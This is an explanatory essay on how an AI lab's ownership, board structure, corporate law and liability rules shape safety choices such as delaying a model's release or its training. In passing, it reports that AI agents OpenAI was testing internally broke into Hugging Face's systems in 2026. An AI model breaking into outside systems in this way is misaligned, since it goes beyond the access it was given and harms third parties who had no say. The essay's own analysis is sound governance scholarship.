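# How the Composition of an AI Lab's Stakeholders Shapes Its Safety Decisions

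## Who has a stake in an AI lab, and which safety decisions can they change?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab's safety decisions are the recurring choices that trade speed or revenue against risk, such as whether to release a model sooner or take longer to make it less likely to do harm. Its stakeholders are its investors, employees, founders, suppliers and customers, and the public. Its stakeholder composition refers only to who its investors, employees, founders and directors are, and how they divide money and power among themselves.

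The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought that stakeholder composition mattered for safety. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it opened to investors in 2019, it capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in control. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two years later, they gave trustees with no financial interest in the company the right to elect a growing number of its directors. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that such designs achieve much by themselves, because formal power is only part of the power over a startup.

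### Who gains and who loses from a release

Financial investors want their stake to rise in value. Venture capital funds expect most of their startups to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to cover the losses, as Weiss explains, so a model that might win a whole market appeals to them. A strategic investor is one that also sells to, buys from or competes with the lab. It may care less about the return on its shares than about early access to technology and talent, or new markets for its own products. A cloud company that owns part of a lab earns money whenever the lab rents its computers, whatever the shares are worth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

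Founders typically take a low salary and a large block of shares, and startup employees make a similar trade on a smaller scale, so a successful release can make both groups rich. They also know the models best, and some of them are frightened. OpenAI researchers signed a petition in 2026 titled "Pacing the Frontier", and one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

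Directors supervise the company on behalf of others, and some own shares. Mission guardians are directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may put the company's mission ahead of investors' profit. They usually own no shares. Both mission guardians and other directors risk their reputations and could, in principle, be sued.

Customers benefit from a better tool but also bear the consequences of its mistakes. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hospital has to answer to a patient, and a bank to a regulator, for what they decide with a model's help. Governments regulate and tax the labs and increasingly depend on them for their own operations, so officials have reasons to want both fast development and restraint.

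The public also has a stake in an AI lab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he also lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among its risks. People who have never bought a lab's shares or subscriptions stand to receive some of these benefits and harms, as do other companies. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers about the risks they face. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for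 them.

### How a company divides money and power

Fernhill, an invented company, has 100 shares, which make up its equity. Its founders hold 45, its employees 10, a venture fund 25 and a cloud supplier 20. An ordinary share carries a cash-flow right, which is a claim to part of the profits, and a control right, which is a vote. The founders would therefore receive $4.5 million of a $10 million payout, but with 45 of the 100 votes they would need another shareholder's support to win a majority.

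Shares don't have to carry votes and profits in the same proportion. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the cloud supplier's carry none, there are 450 + 10 + 25 = 485 votes. The founders hold 93 per cent of the votes but collect 45 per cent of the profits. Lawyers call this a dual-class structure.

Shareholders' claims to money can differ as well. Venture funds usually buy preferred stock. When the company is sold, they can either take back their original investment before anyone else is paid or share in the proceeds like other shareholders. If the fund paid $25 million for its quarter of Fernhill and the company sells for $40 million, the fund takes its $25 million and leaves $15 million for the other 75 shares. Above $100 million, the fund does better by sharing, so in a $1 billion sale it takes $250 million. Between $25 million and $100 million, every extra dollar goes to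 the other holders, so people who own the same company can want to take quite different risks.

Fernhill's shareholders elect a board of directors, the board hires and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive decides nearly everything else. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty, to the company and those it is run for. Who the company is run for is contested. Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh profit against other interests. Investors often negotiate for board seats and veto rights in addition to their votes. Weiss describes a usual pattern in which founders start with full control of the board, come to share it equally with investors as they raise more money, and may end up in the minority. If Fernhill's founders give a trust the right to fill three of the board's five seats,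 the trust controls the board even though it has no claim on the profits.

Fernhill is simpler than the real thing. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it offered shares to the public, lists five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim to money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public and other investors | One per share | Yes |
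| N | Mostly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders formed | 50.1 per cent on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anyone who supplies money, computing power or know-how that a startup cannot do without can also put pressure on it without holding votes or board seats. Weiss regards this informal control as the main blind spot in the labs' designs. OpenAI's board faced such pressure in November 2023, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed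 the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The episode is therefore good evidence of who held power at OpenAI, but it reveals little about how any of them would have treated a dangerous model.

### The decisions themselves

The safety decisions that stakeholders might sway are mostly of these kinds:

- How long to test a model, and what the testers must settle before they stop.
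- Whether to release it.
- Whom to release it to: the lab's own staff, a few vetted customers, or everybody.
- Whether to delay or pause training. OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, by Altman's account to Axios. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks.
- How many people and how much computing power to give to safety work. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security and related work in 2026 and was moving more than 100 others by the end of November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

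The lab's own staff are also users. Engineers can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before using a model this way.

### One model, from finished training to release

By the time OpenAI finishes training a model, many decisions can no longer be changed. Investors and suppliers had their effect earlier, when they provided the money and the machines. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Employees make many of these decisions, and hardly anyone outside the lab sees them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. The harm came from models that were still being tested, so checking only the release would have missed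 it.

Employees then run the formal tests, and they can raise an alarm, refuse to take part or resign. Outside evaluators may also examine the model. They can warn and publish, but Rosenbacke and colleagues found no lab that had said who outside the company could stop anything. An internal Safety Advisory Group then assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Shareholders do not vote on that decision. The vetoes that startup investors negotiate cover strategic corporate decisions such as a new round of financing, so an investor who wants the model released sooner or later has to rely on persuasion or the prospect of further funding.

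At OpenAI, directors can stop a release through the Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the nonprofit that controls the business. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker reports. Senior managers brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, according to The Decoder, so much of what it knows comes from the people it may have to overrule. Its chair, Zico Kolter, confirmed to reporters that it can delay or block a release but declined to say whether it ever has, according to the news agency UNB.

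Once a model is on sale, customers can refuse to buy it or demand safeguards. Governments can act before or after release. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. The newsletter *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* distinguishes this from a pause by the company itself, because the order withdrew existing models but did not restrict work on the next one. Members of the public can protest, sue or lobby, usually at a late stage. If a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can withdraw them.

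At other companies it is harder to tell who makes safety decisions. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for Anthropic to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly faults one company's framework for giving too little detail on which bodies take part in its planning, evaluation and decision stages.

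### What counts as more cautious

A lab is more cautious when it gives up something measurable to lower a risk, such as weeks of time, sales, or researchers' work on its next product. Publishing a safety policy does not count. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including companies as different as Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA, so having a policy does not distinguish careful companies from the rest.

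Documents can also make a company seem less willing to slow down than it is. In October 2026 Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later it delayed its pretraining run without waiting for anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay meets the definition, since the company gave up time and reassigned staff. It is less clear whether shareholders lost money. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, but also that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors valued the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei makes the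 broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, but he has an interest in saying so and the claim is harder to check.

The definition also requires that the sacrifice improve safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the labs' temporary slowdowns after the summer's incidents, but told Fortune (2026) that companies needed to use the extra time to introduce serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing. Counting halted releases would not show whether safety had improved either, because frequent stops may result from vigilant supervisors or from sloppy work earlier on. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore rather know how many decisions changed after someone objected.

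More caution is not always better. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in his September essay Amodei argues that not building AI withholds such benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian governments. A lab that pauses alone might also fall behind its rivals at the frontier without making the world safer. Weiss adds that governance that scares off capital and talent slows useful AI as well as dangerous AI. Some of these arguments suit the people who make them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race whose pace he proposes to set. The drawbacks these arguments describe are still real, so even if a certain kind of investor makes labs slower, someone would still have to show that the slowness did any good.

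### Few labs, many differences, little in public

It is hard to find out which stakeholders make labs slower, because there are only a handful of frontier labs and they differ in founders, investors, legal form, age and products all at once. Anthropic, which delayed a training run, has a trust that elects most of its directors, founders with a majority of the general vote, and many employees who, by Amodei's account, joined because of some responsible practice. Any of these features might explain the delay, and so might a common cause. Founders who worried about AI from the start would have created the trust, attracted the worried employees and delayed the run even if neither the trust nor the employees had affected the decision.

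Secrecy also makes AI labs hard to study. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well these companies are governed "because they're not required to make very much public". The information that labs do release is skewed, since they have more reason to announce a delay that reflects well on them than to disclose that an executive overruled a warning. Most of the statistical evidence on owners and boards comes from companies that weren't building AI, such as mines, factories and banks. Economists can compare hundreds or thousands of these companies, often using accident or failure records that regulators publish.

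## Must a company's directors put shareholders first?

When directors delay a model to make it safer, shareholders may lose money. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for its shareholders' benefit, while stakeholder theory holds that they should also serve employees, customers and others the company affects. US judges enforce shareholder primacy loosely, and directors have more freedom than many of them claim. If judges enforced it strictly, a lab's legal form would matter a great deal, because an ordinary company's board could never choose caution at its shareholders' expense.

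### Whose money pays for caution?

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the best-known defence of shareholder primacy, *A Friedman doctrine*, for the New York Times (Friedman, 1970). He argued that an executive works for the company's owners and should do what they want, which is usually to make as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". In his view, an executive who reduces profits by cutting pollution more than the law requires is spending other people's money on a cause he chose himself. Friedman compared this to a tax, but objected that voters can remove politicians who tax them, whereas nobody elected the executive to decide which public causes deserve money. The executive probably doesn't know how to spend it well either, since he was hired for knowing how to make and sell a product.

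Friedman's view leaves more room for caution than his reputation suggests. He accepted spending that pays for itself in the long run, though he disliked executives calling it social responsibility. He also accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose. By the same reasoning, investors who buy into a lab whose charter states a public mission have less reason to object when the directors pursue it.

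Friedman's argument is weaker where the law lags behind the danger. He wanted elected governments to write the rules and companies to follow them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, doubt that governments can write good rules for AI, because regulators know much less than the labs do and companies can move their research abroad. Friedman's point about expertise is also weaker for AI, because a lab's managers may know little about inflation but know more than most officials about what their model can do.

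### More people to serve, and no exchange rate

In *Strategic Management*, Freeman (1984) defined a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a company's pursuit of its purpose or is affected by it. His reasons for attending to stakeholders were largely practical. In one example, a company sells a product that a campaign group thinks is harmful. Each side can negotiate or fight, and each does best by fighting while the other negotiates. So both fight, and they end up with legal bills and a settlement imposed by a court or regulator, though both would have preferred a compromise. Freeman advised managers to start talking early, and to spend more on the groups that could ruin the company than efficiency seems to justify.

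This advice most benefits groups with power over the company. In *Stakeholder Management*, a reissued chapter of the same book, Freeman (2010) concedes that managers will in practice have to ignore groups with little or no present impact on the company. Hugging Face would probably have been such a group for OpenAI until OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems.

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (1999), the economist Margaret Blair and the law professor Lynn Stout gave boards a different reason to look beyond shareholders. They treat a company as a team that includes everyone who makes investments specific to it, not only shareholders. At an AI lab, the team might include an engineer who has spent five years learning the lab's training system and a supplier that has built a data centre to its design. Neither can fully use that investment elsewhere. No contract can settle in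 advance how to share everything the team will produce, so each member fears that the others will later take too much. Blair and Stout argue that the members solve this problem by giving control to a board that none of them directly commands. The theory explains why a board might disappoint investors in order to treat employees fairly. It gives a board little reason to protect outsiders whom a model might harm, because they have usually invested nothing in the lab.

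In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the economist Michael Jensen objected that managers who are given several goals effectively have none unless they are told how much of one to give up for another. If a two-month delay would cost a lab $400 million and make a serious accident somewhat less likely, directors who must serve investors, staff and the public could defend either choice, and nobody could show that they had failed. Jensen wanted directors to judge every decision by the company's long-run value, and to treat stakeholders well as far as that raised it. He recognised that this serves society only where companies pay for the harm they do, and he left the remaining harm to governments. His rule therefore depends on governments to address the gravest risks from AI, as Friedman's does.

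### What shareholders want besides money

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's premise that a company should serve its shareholders, but they deny that shareholders care only about money. The same people buy electric cars and free-range chicken at some cost to themselves, so there is little reason to think they want their companies to ignore pollution. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they therefore distinguish what the shares are worth from what the shareholders would prefer, all things considered.

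The distinction doesn't matter for charity, because a company can pay out its profits and shareholders can donate them. But Walmart's shareholders may not be able to undo the harm from high-capacity gun magazines by spending their dividends on gun control, at least not as cheaply as Walmart could prevent it by not selling the magazines. A dangerous AI model is more like the magazines than the donation, because shareholders can't use their dividends to take back a model's weights once a lab has published them.

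Hart and Zingales give an example with numbers. A company can run cleanly and make $100, or run dirtily and make $150 while doing $60 of damage to outsiders. Society is better off with the clean choice, which is worth $100 against $90. A shareholder who puts weight λ on damage to others, from 0 for none to 1 for full weight, votes for the clean choice if

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage = 50 ÷ 60 = 5/6.

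That is a demanding standard, since she must count each dollar of harm to strangers as at least 83 cents of her own. But the threshold falls as the damage grows. If the damage were $500, just over 10 cents would be enough. Shareholders who care fairly little about strangers might therefore vote to restrain a product that could do enormous harm, provided they believed the estimate of the harm, which people dispute in the case of AI.

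Hart and Zingales also propose voting as an answer to Jensen's problem. Directors who don't know how to weigh money against harm can ask the shareholders, and online polls are cheap. Hart and Zingales admit that a vote may work badly if shareholders' moral views differ too much. A vote at Anthropic would also be an unusual poll of shareholders, because the co-founders control a majority of the general vote.

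### Why a shareholder who cares still sells

A company can end up making the dirty choice even if most of its shareholders would vote for the clean one. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for companies' tendency to shed social commitments under market pressure. In their model, that pressure comes from a takeover bid.

Imagine that the clean company has a great many small shareholders and that the figures above are for a single share. The board is running the company cleanly, so a share trades at $100. A bidder who cares only about money knows that it would be worth $150 if the company turned dirty. He offers $120 to anyone who will sell, whether or not he ends up with a majority. He adds that if he does win control, he will force out everyone who held on, at $110 a share. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution faces these outcomes:

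| | She sells | She keeps her share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bid fails | $120, and she can buy back in at $100 | A share worth $100 |
| The bid succeeds | $120 | $110 |

She does better by selling in either case. Her conscience hardly affects the decision, because her one share will almost certainly not determine who wins. If the chance that it does is one in 100,000, even a shareholder who counts the $60 of damage in full should expect her sale to cause less than a tenth of a cent of it, while she gains at least $10. In a vote, she would weigh the whole damage, because her vote matters only if it is decisive and so she would decide as if it were.

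The other shareholders reason as she does and sell. The bidder makes $30 a share, and the company turns dirty even though most of its owners would have voted against the change. A board that foresees such a bid has reason to turn the company dirty first.

Nobody has a matching incentive to rescue a dirty company. A rich environmentalist would have to pay $150 for a share that would be worth $100 after she cleaned the company up. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent, so she would not accept the $50 loss. They also try other assumptions. If people felt guilty about failing to prevent harm, some would mount a rescue, but only if they already owned a large enough stake. If shareholders acted only as they would want everyone to act, they might refuse to sell to the polluter, but this assumption also implies that they would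 never shirk at work or sell an overpriced car.

Takeovers of this kind are now rare. Delaware judges have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price, and many boards have defences that oblige a bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales therefore think the drift may be weaker than it was. They expect some of it to continue because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise share value. Martin Shkreli, who raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, defended himself by citing such a duty under Delaware law. Hart and Zingales think he could safely have refused to raise the price by arguing that the increase would ruin the company's reputation, as it did.

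A hostile bidder couldn't take over Anthropic this way either, because of the votes its founders and trust hold. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that AI labs drift toward profit in another way, under pressure from employees and suppliers with a claim on future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, can press for profit even where ordinary shareholders have little power.

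Competition makes the moral choice harder. Hart and Zingales describe a company whose only rival has already chosen a cheaper, dirty technology. If the company stays clean, it may lose the whole market to the rival, which might then do more damage than the company would have done with the dirty technology. They leave open whether the company should switch too. AI labs use the same reasoning to justify staying at the frontier, and shareholders who care about safety could accept it in good faith.

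### What directors did when they were free to protect others

In 2019 the chief executives of more than 180 large US companies promised, through the Business Roundtable, to deliver value to all their stakeholders. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2020) argues that directors and executives have little to gain by keeping such promises, so they will protect stakeholders only as far as this also helps shareholders. It adds that the promises could do harm by shielding managers from shareholders and easing the pressure on legislators to pass laws that protect stakeholders. McDonnell and Rozenshtein have a similar worry about AI, that unusual company structures will lull regulators into doing too little.

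Bebchuk and Tallarita then looked for evidence outside frontier AI. More than thirty US states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, suppliers, communities and others when they decide whether to sell the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined 110 sales under these statutes, in 17 states, between 2000 and 2019. Each sale was worth at least $50 million, and each buyer was a private equity firm or was backed by one. Such buyers borrow heavily and have strong reasons to cut costs. The paper cites a study in which employment fell by 13 per cent within two years of private equity buyouts of public companies. Directors who cared about employees therefore had good reason to ask for protections.

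The directors bargained hard, and in 78 per cent of the sales the buyer improved its terms. Shareholders typically received 25 per cent more than the earlier share price. The median executive team made about $13 million on its shares and another $8 million in employment-related payments. In a third of the sales, the buyer committed to keeping the chief executive or other top managers. The directors generally obtained nothing for anyone else, and the few protections they did obtain were mostly cosmetic.

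Heinz was one of the larger cases. Its executives received about $394 million (in 2020 dollars) from the sale. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced it would cut 600 jobs, 350 of them in Pittsburgh, which the sale documents had named as the brand's global home.

The study had no comparison group of sales in states without such statutes, but directors obtained so few protections that the statutes can't have achieved much. A bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that selling a company is an unusual decision. Shareholders have to approve the price, and many of the directors are about to leave, whereas a board deciding whether to release a model will still be there to face the consequences. Bebchuk and colleagues considered other explanations, including the need for shareholder approval and doubts about what the statutes allowed, and judged the leaders' own incentives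 more plausible. If they are right, the result should apply to a lab only to the extent that its directors have similar incentives.

In *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* (2020), the Oxford economist Colin Mayer replied to the earlier article that the choice between the two camps is a false one. He thinks a company should commit itself to a purpose, and should profit from solving other people's problems but not from causing them. Law, ownership and pay should then hold its directors to that purpose. On this account, the constituency statutes failed because they allowed directors to protect others but did not require them to. That is a fair reply to the study, but a requirement only helps if somebody can enforce it. The public benefit corporation (PBC) is the closest that US company law comes to Mayer's idea.

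### What US courts require of an ordinary company

Two cases are central to the law on ordinary companies. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued because Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends. He wanted to spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars, and had made clear that he thought shareholders had made enough. Michigan's Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and ordered Ford to pay out about $19 million. The court let him go ahead with the expansion because the judges did not consider themselves business experts.

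In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence adopted by the two men who controlled the classified-advertising site craigslist. They wanted to keep eBay, which owned more than a quarter of the shares, from ever changing the site's community-minded culture. The judge would not accept a policy openly meant not to maximise the company's value for its shareholders, but he did not tell craigslist to start charging for more of its advertisements.

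Between such extremes, directors rely on the business judgment rule, under which judges do not second-guess a decision if the directors informed themselves and had no personal conflict of interest. Weiss explains that to overcome the rule, a shareholder must show that the directors acted in bad faith or that the decision was utterly irrational. Directors have much less freedom when they sell the company for cash, because its shareholders can no longer benefit later from kindness to employees. Some scholars whom Weiss cites conclude that shareholder primacy is practically unenforceable unless directors admit to ignoring it. Ford and the owners of craigslist both came close to admitting this.

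### The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation

Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) allow directors to be more candid. Under section 362 of the state's corporation law, a PBC is a for-profit company that names at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. It doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so Jensen's objection applies in full.

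Judges defer to how directors strike the balance much as they defer to other business decisions. Directors comply if they are informed and disinterested and at least one person "of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" their decision. After careful discussion, a PBC's board could probably satisfy the law either by releasing a risky model or by holding it back for six months.

Section 367 limits who can sue over how directors balance competing interests. The plaintiffs must be shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A pension fund with a modest stake in a listed lab would qualify. A patient harmed by the lab's model would not, nor would an employee without shares, although both might have claims under other laws. A shareholder could sue over neglected safety, but most shareholders would have more to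 gain by suing over lost profits. Weiss notes that nobody has reported a suit in Delaware to enforce a PBC's social mission.

Hart and Zingales doubted from the start that judges could do much with a mission statement. McDonnell and Rozenshtein also warn that managers can use the public mission as a pretext while they pursue profit. They called the public benefit corporation (PBC) a fig leaf in 2024, when OpenAI was considering becoming one. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a stronger safeguard, since a nonprofit chooses directors at OpenAI and a trust does so at Anthropic, but PBC status does not itself provide either body.

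### Could an ordinary board put safety first?

Weiss argues that a lab barely needs the PBC form to be careful. An unsafe product can bring lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation, and a young company may not survive them. Its directors can therefore say, usually with some truth, that safety protects long-run value. In one of his examples, a safety feature has an even chance of raising a $100 million startup's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. On average the company gains $5 million, so even a shareholder who cares only about profit should approve. If a shareholder did sue, the business judgment rule would probably defeat the claim. Venture investors rarely sue founders anyway, because doing so would hurt their reputation with other founders.

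The argument is convincing about what directors may do, but it is weaker when most of the benefit of caution goes to outsiders. Suppose instead that a feature costs the startup $10 million, saves it $4 million in expected lawsuits and spares the public $50 million in expected harm. Society gains from the feature, but the company loses $6 million. The directors might still get away with adding it, since a judge would be slow to question their forecast. But they could not honestly tell shareholders that they expected it to pay for itself, and Weiss himself warns that misleading investors about this balance could be securities fraud. A PBC's directors could tell shareholders the real reason, which is that the feature protects the public.

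Weiss's reassurance also depends partly on the customs of private startups. A listed company has many shareholders who will never need a founder's goodwill, so fear of a bad reputation restrains them less. The business judgment rule still protects the company's directors.

However, permission to protect other stakeholders doesn't give directors a reason to do so. The directors in the 110 company sales had explicit permission to protect employees and hardly used it. The PBC form gives directors no stronger personal reason to use theirs, so a lab's legal form can explain only a small part of its caution. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs, so the form can't explain any difference between them. Anthropic's six-week training delay isn't good evidence that the form matters either. Anthropic was already a PBC when it was releasing models quickly, and an ordinary board could have defended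 a pause to improve security as good for long-run value.

PBC status should matter most when directors want to give up more money than they expect to recover, are willing to say so, and face a shareholder who is ready to sue. Even then, someone must first have chosen directors who want to make that sacrifice. McDonnell and Rozenshtein therefore see more promise in changing who chooses the directors than in rewriting their duties.

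## When would profit-seeking owners choose caution?

At most companies the shareholders choose the directors, so a lab's caution depends partly on whether caution pays for its shareholders. A shareholder who cares only about money may still want to delay a release if a disaster would cost them enough. Their other investments, and whether the lab would be liable for the harm it causes, can matter much more than how long they plan to keep their shares.

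### One release, four ways to count the loss

Suppose a lab with equity worth $100 billion has finished training a model. Releasing it now rather than after more tests would earn the lab an extra $2 billion. The tests would cut the chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A disaster would wipe out the lab's equity and do $1,000 billion of harm to others, including $600 billion to other companies on the stock market. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

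The tests lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, so they are worth 1 per cent of whatever someone would lose in it:

expected loss avoided = (2% − 1%) × loss in a disaster

| | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss avoided by testing | Best choice if delay costs $0.5 billion | If it costs $2 billion | If it costs $9 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner who sells before the risk can show | $0 | $0 | Release | Release | Release |
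| Long-term owner of the lab alone | $100 billion | $1 billion | Test | Release | Release |
| Diversified owner | $700 billion | $7 billion | Test | Test | Release |
| Society | $1,100 billion | $11 billion | Test | Test | Test |

A longer horizon changes the decision only when the delay costs less than $1 billion. The delay here costs $2 billion, so the long-term owner makes the same choice as the owner who is about to sell. Owning the rest of the market changes the decision for any cost up to $7 billion.

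These results assume that everyone decides by average outcomes and that waiting costs only $2 billion. If users would also miss $10 billion of benefits during the delay, society would do better with the early release. The results depend even more on how much the tests reduce the risk. If they cut it only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent, every estimate of the loss avoided falls to a tenth, and the tests are not worth $2 billion to anyone. Two people with identical shares can therefore disagree about a delay because they judge the danger differently.

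Testing is also worth less to owners the later the disaster would come. If it would come ten years after the release, and owners discount future losses at 7 per cent a year, testing is worth about half as much, or $3.6 billion to the diversified owner and $0.5 billion to the long-term owner of the lab.

### An owner who is about to sell

Selling early protects an owner only if the buyer doesn't know about the risk. Buyers who knew the lab had skipped the tests would pay $1 billion less for it, because its equity would have an extra 1 per cent chance of becoming worthless. The seller would then bear the same $1 billion cost as a long-term owner.

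Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, explains how a seller can escape this cost even when investors are perfectly rational. In his model, managers sell some of their shares each year and can raise this year's profit by giving up more profit next year, for instance by neglecting customers who would have stayed loyal. Investors see the profit but not the neglect. They expect managers to do this, so they mark every company down. They would also mark down the company of a manager who refused, so the manager would gain nothing by refusing. Managers and investors would both prefer an honest arrangement but can't reach one.

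In the model, a manager keeps borrowing from next year until the last extra dollar of profit this year costs the company this much next year:

(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π) × (1 + πα ÷ r)

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of his shares that the manager sells, and α is how much an extra dollar of profit today raises investors' profit forecast for each later year. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a manager who never sells will sacrifice up to $1.10 of next year's profit to report one more dollar now, which is the right limit for the company. If he sells a fifth of his shares and α is 0.3, he will sacrifice up to $2.20.

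Safety testing fits this argument well because investors can see a new data centre but can't easily see how thoroughly a lab has tested a model. If they assume that labs cut corners, a lab that runs the extra tests gives up $2 billion and gets no better price for its shares. Outside evaluators could help. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September 2026 Amodei promised third-party evaluators permanent access to Anthropic on the same level as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This access would affect the share price only if investors learned what the evaluators found. Even then, the seller's stake in testing would rise only from nothing to $1 billion.

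Stein expected less of this pressure at start-ups, because investors can learn little about their later profits from their current ones. AI labs may face more of it. If investors judge a lab by whether it has the best model, an early release improves the signal they watch, much as inflated profits do in Stein's theory. He also warned that the theory would be hard to test with accounting data, since managers are most likely to cut things that accounts don't show.

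### Harm that the lab can't pay for

The long-term owner ignores most of the damage because of limited liability. Shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to pay the company's debts. Victims of the disaster might win $1 trillion in court and find that the lab has nothing left.

Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people ignore any harm they could cause beyond what they can pay for. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million of assets may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than the $100 million. The less a company owns, the less care it takes, and below some level it takes none. A richer lab should be more careful for the same reason. If the lab in the earlier example were worth $200 billion, testing would save its long-term owner $2 billion, just enough to cover the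 cost of the delay.

The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Suppose that lawsuits are the only thing that could destroy the lab's equity, and that judges would accept the extra tests as sufficient care. A lab that runs the tests would owe nothing after a disaster, so testing would remove a 2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. That would make it worth $2 billion to the long-term owner, twice as much as under strict liability. Shavell therefore found the problem less serious under negligence, although that rule helps only if judges can tell which tests were good enough, and they may have little basis for judging this with a new kind of AI model.

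A government could instead make the lab buy insurance for the full $1,000 billion. If a disaster would ruin the lab in any case, as in the original example, a fair premium would be $20 billion without the tests and $10 billion with them. The tests would save the owner $10 billion in premiums and $1 billion in expected losses on the shares, and the total of $11 billion equals their value to society. Even an owner about to sell would want the tests if the premium were due before the sale.

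This works only if the insurer can check whether the lab ran the tests. If it can't, the premium is the same either way and the incentive disappears. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance could then make companies less careful, because they would no longer be risking their own assets in a lawsuit. An insurer would also need $1 trillion, or it would be in the same position as the lab.

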